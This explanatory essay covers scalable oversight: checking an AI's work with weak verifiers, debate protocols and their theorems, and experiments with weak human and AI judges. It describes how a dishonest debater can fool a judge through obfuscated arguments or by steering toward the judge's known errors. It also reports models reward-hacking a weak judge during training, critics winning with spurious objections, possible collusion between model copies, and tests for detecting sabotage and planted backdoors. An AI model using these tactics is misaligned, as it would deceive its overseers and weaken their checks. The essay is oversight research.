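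Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if the lawyer would approve every one. The prover claims the contract is acceptable, and the verifier can ask the lawyer about only 100 clauses. If one clause in a random position is bad, the verifier misses it 90% of the time. Questioning the prover doesn't help, because the prover can reply exactly as it would if the contract were flawless. Barbara and colleagues use the same idea in their proof, with two oracles that differ at one random point. Debate is one way to solve this problem, because a second prover can point to the bad clause.

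Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and restrict the computation instead. They require it to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. For instance, suppose a company wants to know whether most of 10,000 customer letters are complaints, and a human reader would classify 4,000 of them as complaints. To make "yes" come out, the prover has to misreport more than 1,000 letters, or 10% of the total. The protocol has three parts:

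1. The prover commits to a full list of answers, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The prover shows, by an interactive proof, that this list leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 50 letters at random and has a person read them.

If the prover lied about at least 10% of the letters, the probability that all 50 readings agree with the list is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a simple count like this one, the company could estimate the answer from a sample of letters without using the prover. The method becomes useful when the judgements feed into a long calculation that the verifier cannot carry out.

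Chen and colleagues defend the restriction because human judgement is error-prone, so an output that depends on a single answer means little. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That doesn't solve the problem with the contract. If 11 lawyers vote on each of its 1,000 clauses, changing 6 of the 11,000 votes can still reverse the verdict. To catch so small a fraction of false votes, the verifier would have to sample roughly 1,800 votes, which is more than one per clause. The method is therefore suited to judging overall quality but not to finding a single disastrous flaw.

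Guan and colleagues found a more efficient protocol for robust computations. It relies on saving and restoring an AI model's state. The verifier asks the model about one part of its work, restores the earlier state, and asks about another part. Restoring the state removes any record of the previous question, so the model cannot adjust its answers to fit the other questions. The method fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

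In their experiment, the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits from a few pixels. The verifier needed a median of about 76 calls to it, even for a computation that makes 67 million calls. In that largest case, checking took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. For computations with fewer than about seven million calls, checking was slower than running them directly.

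### Is checking easier in general?

In his 2022 essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", Paul Christiano argued that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every area of research and development. He was answering the claim that people could not verify an AI's contributions to research on AI safety. Later that year John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, published "Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General".

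Computer programs illustrate Wentworth's thesis. Anyone can write a program that never deletes a file, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. So checking can be impossible in general even when generating is easy. NP gives the opposite impression only because it excludes, by definition, problems without easily checked certificates.

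However, a checker doesn't have to judge every program. It can reject any program that comes without a proof, so the author has to supply one. Until recently, that took too much work for most purposes. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres in 1998, a panel of referees checked his proof for years and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales estimated that a formal proof took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. AI is thus making it much easier, at least in mathematics, to supply answers in a form that weak checkers can handle. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October because of a sign error had no Lean code.

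Wentworth also has a more practical worry, that buyers do not know what to check. His example was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows some of the room's air outside as it cools and so draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere. The owner feels a cold breeze and is satisfied. Christiano disputed how much cooling the design wastes and whether buyers were really making a mistake. Formal proof cannot help with flaws that nobody knows to check for, because a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. Christiano's claim is more convincing for work with a stated goal and a visible result than for assurances that nothing is wrong.

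Language models do not always benefit when an answer is easier to check than to find. In *Mind the Gap*, Yuda Song, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much models improved when they scored their own answers and kept the best. Models pretrained with more computation tended to gain more. The gain was close to zero on factual questions, where a model that does not know an answer usually cannot recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, which take only a few simple steps to check, some of the largest models gained a great deal, but most models gained nothing.

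Combining imperfect checkers helps to pick out correct answers. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had a mid-sized open model write many answers to each question, then chose among them by weighting and combining the judgements of several imperfect models. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, about as often as those of o3-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI.

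How well a checker works also depends on the strength of the system that wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Yefan Zhou, Austin Xu and colleagues had language models judge each other's solutions to problems with known answers. The same checker caught the mistakes of weak models more easily than those of strong ones, whose wrong solutions tended to be more coherent. A checker will therefore tend to do worse against strong systems than its record against weak ones suggests, unless, like sum-check, it has a guarantee that holds against every prover.

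## Debate between two strong reasoners before a weak judge

A single prover can hide one bad clause in a contract of 1,000, but if a second prover earns a reward for finding it, the judge only has to read the clause that the second prover names. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 to train AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Their protocol, debate, is a game with three steps:

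1. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, whose gain equals the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears this one line of argument out of an enormous tree of possible ones, and nothing about beaches or the weather. The hope is that strong debaters will pick the line that matters. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

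### What perfect debaters can prove

A polynomial-time judge can decide the problems in P on its own. If one debater presents an argument that nobody challenges, the judge can also confirm "yes" answers to problems in NP, because the argument can contain a certificate. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.

The proof uses a game on a logical formula. A small example is "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* such that at least one of *x* and *y* is 1, and *y* and *z* differ", where each variable can be 0 or 1. Alice argues that the formula is true and Bob argues that it is false. Alice chooses *x*, Bob chooses *y*, then Alice chooses *z*, and the judge checks whether the three values meet both conditions.

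Alice can win by opening with *x* = 1 and then setting *z* to the opposite of Bob's *y*. If she opened with *x* = 0, Bob could win by playing *y* = 0. If Alice must instead choose both *x* and *z* before Bob chooses *y*, Bob can win by copying her *z*, so the reordered formula is false.

The same reasoning works for any number of variables, starting from the last move. If that move is Alice's, she can win when some value passes the test, which is what "there is" means. If it is Bob's, she wins only when both of his values pass, which is what "for every" means. Working backward one move at a time shows that Alice can force a win if the formula is true and Bob can if it is false. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the formula, but the judge tests only one of them. By a standard theorem, any question in PSPACE can be converted into a formula of this kind with polynomial length,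 which completes the proof.

Debate can greatly extend what a weak judge can compute, assuming that PSPACE is larger than P. Shamir's single-prover protocol also reaches PSPACE, but debate works even when the judge is an oracle, because the debaters need only the judge's verdict at the end.

Counting primes illustrates what the debaters have to do. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to say how many lie in each half, and she answers four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half has only two, so he challenges that count. Alice then claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count. After two more challenges, she is left claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can refute. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 challenges, but the judge still only has to test one number and check that Alice's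 counts add up.

The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and for numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ that means counting an astronomical number of primes.
- They are equally able. If Bob misses the reply that refutes Alice, her false claim stands.
- They are opposed. Two copies of one model that preferred to cooperate could agree not to expose each other.
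- The judge applies the final test correctly.

Chen and colleagues cite the second assumption, and the need for one debater to be truthful, as reasons to look for protocols with a single prover. Irving and colleagues hope training will produce truthfulness, rather than assuming it directly, since a debater who expects a false answer to be refuted does better with a true one. Whether training does this is an empirical question.

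### Reading 23 bits out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Its simplest result is about circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1.

Take a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or 1,048,576. Alice claims that it outputs 0 on some input, and Bob claims that it outputs 1.

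1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, which takes a little over a million bits.
2. Bob writes the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. Twenty bits are enough to number every gate. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can simply name that one.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs. If she wrote 0 for an AND gate with inputs 1 and 1, she loses.

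The judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. In general, the judge reads log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits, so doubling the circuit's size adds one bit. If the true output is 1, a table that ends in 0 must contain at least one wrong gate, and Bob can find it by evaluating the circuit himself. If Alice is right and has filled in the table honestly, there is no wrong gate for Bob to name.

Neither debater needs unlimited computing power here, because each only evaluates a circuit of a million gates. The 23 bits leave out some of the judge's work, because the judge must also know the circuit's wiring to look up which two values feed the gate Bob named.

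The trick also shortens other debates. After the formula game, Alice can write out the judge's final calculation, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, although the debaters again need unlimited power. No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, using each to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge must therefore read about 20. Choosing places at random saves at most about three bits.

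In cross-examination, one debater commits to everything and the other picks the point of attack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a version that also deals with ambiguity. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes below 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four, because she has counted 5 twice. Whichever half Bob challenges, she can say that "between" includes 5 in that half but not in the other. To prevent this, the protocol saves a copy of Alice when she makes the claim. Bob can question the copy, which doesn't know which half he will attack, and then quote its answers to the judge.

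Copies of a debater can also answer questions about any line of an argument too long to write down. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but nobody found a factor until Cole in 1903. Imagine a debate in 1890 in which Alice claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 12 billion. So she makes two subclaims: there is no factor up to 6 billion, and there is none from 6 to 12 billion. Bob knows from Lucas's work that one of them is false, but he doesn't know which. If he guesses, Alice can split the range again, and he will probably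 end up challenging a true statement.

An obfuscated argument is a flawed argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Researchers already knew that such arguments were possible in theory, and in 2020 Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct them in ordinary language. In their experiments, human debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, before judges who knew little physics. The judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

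At first the dishonest debaters won by being evasive, using ambiguous words, or making true statements with misleading implications. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each tactic, but they had no rule that worked against obfuscation. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had studied. They do not report how often such arguments won and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

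To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a related statement A that seems about 50% likely and that Bob cannot settle. She then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. She can defend each assertion with a similar split, without adding errors, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which one is false. A judge who examined one at random would find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time.

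Under the obvious rule, a critic who cannot point to a flaw loses, so Alice wins with her false claim. But if the judge accepts Bob's general doubt instead, a dishonest critic can defeat any long and correct argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both debates, the judge hears one side say that every step is almost certainly right and the other say that so many steps probably include an error.

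An honest debater could try to explain why one argument deserves more confidence than the other. This might work for 2⁶⁷ − 1, because Lucas's method comes with a proof. But a physicist may distrust an argument only because that way of approaching problems tends to go wrong, which is hard to demonstrate to a layperson. Honest arguments in the experiments were also long. One already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

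Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial amounts of work, judges can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, which is NP with a checker that can use randomness. Most of debate's theoretical advantage over a single unchallenged argument therefore disappears, though debate might still save the judge a lot of reading.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to forbid Alice from making claims she can't fully support. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has her write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and for an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*.

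People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She has to state the probability, say 3/4, that a human rater would agree the study is flawed. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

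Small errors in many such probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if no probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer is off by less than *K*δ, for some fixed *K*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but does not depend on the length of the argument. The protocol is still far from practical, since with *K* = 1 the published version requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, but not how many a real debate would need.

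The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that someone must write out the whole argument. An AI that submitted a large change to a program would have to document how and why every line works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The method rejects a true claim if every such document would be too long to write. For example, a model might correctly judge a chess position from patterns it learned in millions of games, but have no list of steps that a human could check to reach the same verdict.

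### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted Alice to be able to expand only the part of the argument under dispute. In their prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who splits claims into subclaims, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each one is. It goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes". Alice is more likely to earn an initial reward the more probability he puts on her answer.
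2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives an answer to each subclaim, and so to the claim. Alice gains points from Bob if this answer differs from his earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
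5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with higher stakes each time.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the original protocol, Bob has to name the false one and fails nine times out of ten. Here he can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent with his view that the whole claim is false, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. If she bet that 90% was too low for one of the subclaims and a human then judged it, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero.

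If Alice's claim is true and Bob gives it a low probability, he must then either give her subclaims sensible probabilities, which contradict his first estimate and earn her points, or underrate some of them. If he underrates some, she picks the one he underrates most, and he faces the same choice again at higher stakes. Eventually a human judgement settles the dispute.

Bob's one way to escape is to spread his error over many steps. Suppose all 100 steps of a correct proof are necessary. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being right. His answers then imply that the claim is false, but each estimate is off by only 0.01, so Alice gains very little. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that each split is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at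 most ρε, however the errors depend on one another.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most do. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn this. If someone reversed 50 of them at random, each of the 200 would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly be wrong, so ρ is 4. For the proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100.

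The definition matters because the one in the first preprint led to an error in the main theorem. It used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one subclaim is given the answers to others. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

With *d* rounds, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim she poses gets an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she always lies, there is a Bob who holds her average score to at most a small number η. Bob's computation can involve consulting Alice's own strategy many times. For questions of length *n* and splits into *q* subclaims, the bound on its size is proportional to

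*q* · 2³*q* · *n* · *d*² / η², where the exponent of 2 is 3*q*.

The factor of 2 to the power 3*q* is about a billion for ten subclaims and has 271 digits for 300 studies. The guarantee is therefore useless for splitting the drug question directly, even though the question is stable. Alice has to use narrow splits, and each of those must be stable too.

The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists for each of Alice's strategies, but training would have to find him. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. The guarantee covers his average result over many questions rather than each one.

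Prover-estimator debate rejects true claims if Alice knows only unstable ways to split them into subclaims. An honest Bob can still defeat false arguments that are unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might require formal proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one mistake can invalidate the whole argument, and use debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

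### Choosing the step at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that covers the same stable problems. In each round, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there. After *d* rounds, a person judges the one remaining claim.

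In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 200 favourable studies at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 50 of them do not support it, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a bad one, even if he doesn't know which ones are bad. Over *d* rounds, he catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is 1/1,024, and about 4,700 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability. An honest Alice wins all of them. By comparison, a tree that splits every claim into 300 parts for five rounds has 2.4 trillion endpoints. Unlike the prover-estimator result, this guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

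Alice expands only the branch that Bob picks, but she still has to correctly answer every subclaim she poses. Bob has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't have to solve any of them. The protocol rejects true claims when every split that Alice can find is too sensitive. For example, if she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would overturn the majority. In that case ρ is 50, and she loses under any lower limit, even if she is right. Raising the limit allows more arguments, but the number of debates grows as ρᵈ.

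Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can avoid this requirement if it can only put questions to human judgement and cannot inspect how that judgement works. Suppose every split in Alice's tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the tree's endpoints are different. Then Bob and the judge together need at least 0.9ρᵈ answers to be right 95% of the time, even if they see the whole tree. For the contract with 1,000 clauses, where any bad clause is fatal, this comes to 900 answers. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound because Bob predicts the human verdict on every clause himself and the judge reads only one.

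Barnes and Christiano had suggested something similar in 2020, that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are either small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate handles the small arguments, and the two later protocols handle the robust ones. Barnes and Christiano also believed that many important decisions depend on arguments of neither kind, and nobody has yet found a protocol for those.

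### What the judge has to get right

All these theorems define the correct answer by the judge's own answers to the smallest questions. Suppose that in the earlier game of counting primes, the judge makes a single mistake and thinks that 91 is prime. There are 31 primes below 128, but Alice claims 32. Each time she splits a range, she adds the extra prime to the part that contains 91. All her other counts are true, so Bob can only challenge the part that contains 91. After seven challenges, the judge agrees that 91 is prime and Alice wins. Under the theorems' definition, her answer of 32 is correct, because the judge would call 32 numbers below 128 prime.

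A random check of the 128 numbers would probably miss 91, so the judge's mistake would rarely matter, but in a debate it matters every time because Alice can steer toward it. If the rules let Bob continue, he could point out that 7 × 13 = 91, and the outcome would then depend on whether the judge can multiply. But some mistaken beliefs, such as those about what is fair or which expert is reliable, may not contain any smaller step that the judge is sure to get right.

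Irving and colleagues expect that once a judge is good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They do not know whether people are good enough. One reason for doubt is belief bias, people's tendency to accept a bad argument for a conclusion they already hold. Doubly-efficient debate allows for judgements that vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it can be extended to a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions.

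## How weak judges have done in experiments

The theorems about debate assume a judge who answers the last, smallest question correctly, and only experiments can show how well real judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, went through one of five procedures, and chose again. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

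Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under the baseline, consultancy, fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. This stands in for ordinary training on human ratings, where nobody has a reason to point out the flaws in an answer.

Some of debate's gain may be luck. Guessing gets half the answers right, so the debate group would have risen from 41.3% to about 50% if they had guessed again. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are a fairer comparison, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups of about a hundred people.

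Confident judges were right more often. Of the judges who read a debate about the statement they were judging, 61.3% chose correctly afterwards. Among the roughly one in four who were at least 85% confident, 75% did.

AI judges gained less consistently from reading the debates. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

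### What makes a judge weak

Researchers would like to test debate on questions that nobody can answer, but then nobody could score the results. They use questions with known answers instead and handicap the judge in one of three ways:

- They withhold a text that the debaters can read.
- They use a smaller or older model as the judge.
- They use people who are not experts in the subject.

Withholding a text from the judge creates a gap in information. The judge may be as clever as the debaters and would need no help if allowed to read the text. Non-expert judges mostly lack knowledge, but also some skill in reasoning about the subject. Using a smaller model as the judge comes closest to a real gap in reasoning ability, because it is given the same problem as the debaters but can work out less. It is still an imperfect stand-in for a person supervising a superhuman AI, since small models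 fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long transcript.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested smaller or older models as judges. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, a second copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge saw the problem, the answer and both sides' arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. The baseline had no critic. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

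| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

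The gap in problem-solving does not explain which judges gained, since the programming pair with the widest gap of the three gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions separated the successes from the failures: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the two failures, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

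Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from a single independent critique.

Elasky and colleagues cite similar results from earlier OpenAI studies, published in 2022 and 2024, in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models are better critics, but their answers are harder to criticise. Whether oversight becomes easier or harder as models grow depends on which of these two trends is faster.

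Debate may not be the best format for a very weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. A weak judge may find it easier to follow how two models reach agreement than to decide between sophisticated opposing arguments. However, cooperation removes one of debate's main protections, because two strong systems could also agree on something false.

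Adding more judges is another option. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote of people's judgements after a debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further.

Panels of AI judges were more fragile. The experimenters gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them deliberate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. Copies of one model therefore make a poor jury, just as they make poor voters in a tree of copies that share the same mistakes.

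### Training against a weak judge

All of these experiments used finished models. Training is a harder test because the debaters get thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, and the only reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It went like this:

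1. Alice, one role of the trained model, writes a solution.
2. Bob, another role of the same model, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

In the baseline, without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This is typical reward hacking, where a model learns to earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model got 74.7% of new problems right with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers.

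The judge solved only about 67% of these problems, so even without a critic it helped train a model better than itself. A gain of two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without true answers nobody would know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the trained model became more accurate but its critic learned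 to win with spurious objections.

A weaker judge was hacked sooner, but giving Alice a rebuttal made up for this. Rebuttals did not help in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where nobody had trained the critic to beat the judge. They may help only when the critic has learned to mislead.

### Hidden texts and visible problems

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images in 2018. The debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify the images. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people arguments for two competing answers to hard questions about a story they had not read in full. Neither the arguments nor an added round of counter-arguments made people more accurate, but well-chosen passages from the story did.

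In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, except for verified quotations that the debaters could show. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Nearly half of the judges' errors in debate came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid. In consultancy, about half came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence, and more skilled consultants would probably cause more of these errors.

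Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the debaters with AI models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they answered without help or the story. AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, they became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, but Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that this comparison is flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made it unusually easy to fool.

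A team led by Zachary Kenton then tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the experimenters assigned the consultant a side at random. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge could not see the text the questions were about. The results were mixed in mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks where the judge saw the whole problem.

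The choice of baseline explains part of this. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time can leave a judge worse off than no adviser would, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. In the later experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer defended its own answer, which makes the baseline fairer.

The rest of the difference comes from the evidence a debater can give the judge. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. A judge who has not read the story can only guess, but one verified quotation in which the captain orders the crew to say nothing may answer the question. Like a certificate, the quotation is hard to find without the text but easy to check.

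When the question is whether a proof contains an error, the judge already has every line, so a debater can add only a reason to doubt one of them. A judge who could not find the error alone may not be able to tell whether the objection is sound. The judge also starts with its own opinion, which a clever objection can make less accurate. Debate's success in experiments that hide a text from the judge is therefore good evidence that it brings out relevant facts, but weak evidence that it makes up for the judge's weaker reasoning.

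### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system gets stronger. They treated oversight as two-player games and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. They estimated how a model's skill at each game depends on its general ability, also expressed as an Elo score.

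They used these estimates to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

- 51.7% for debate
- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about finding hidden traitors
- 10.0% for finding a backdoor that another model had planted in code
- 9.4% for a war game

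The rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger. Smaller steps make each stage easier but add more stages that can fail.

The four games have different rules, and some may favour the overseer even when both sides are equally capable, so debate's lead may partly reflect its rules. The numbers come from curves fitted to current models, and a new way of deceiving an overseer, or of catching deception, could change those curves.

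### Judging research

Supervising AI that does safety research would require judging work that has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published by Anthropic, tests whether a model can pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

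*TASTE* did not test debate, but its result matters for debate because a critic helps only if it judges better than the judge. If no available model can tell a good proposal from a bad one, none can be a useful critic. The test is small, though, and people's score of 77% suggests that the experts' labels are partly a matter of opinion. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on a related task, detecting deliberate sabotage in AI safety research, and found little to no benefit over a lone judge.

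### Yudkowsky and Irving on persuasive falsehoods

In August 2026 Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have opposite expectations about debate, argued for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on AI alignment. Irving co-invented debate as a safety method and is now chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opens by saying that he expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signals strong disagreement. They disagreed about whether anything can protect a judge from persuasive falsehoods, and about what experiments on systems below superhuman level can show.

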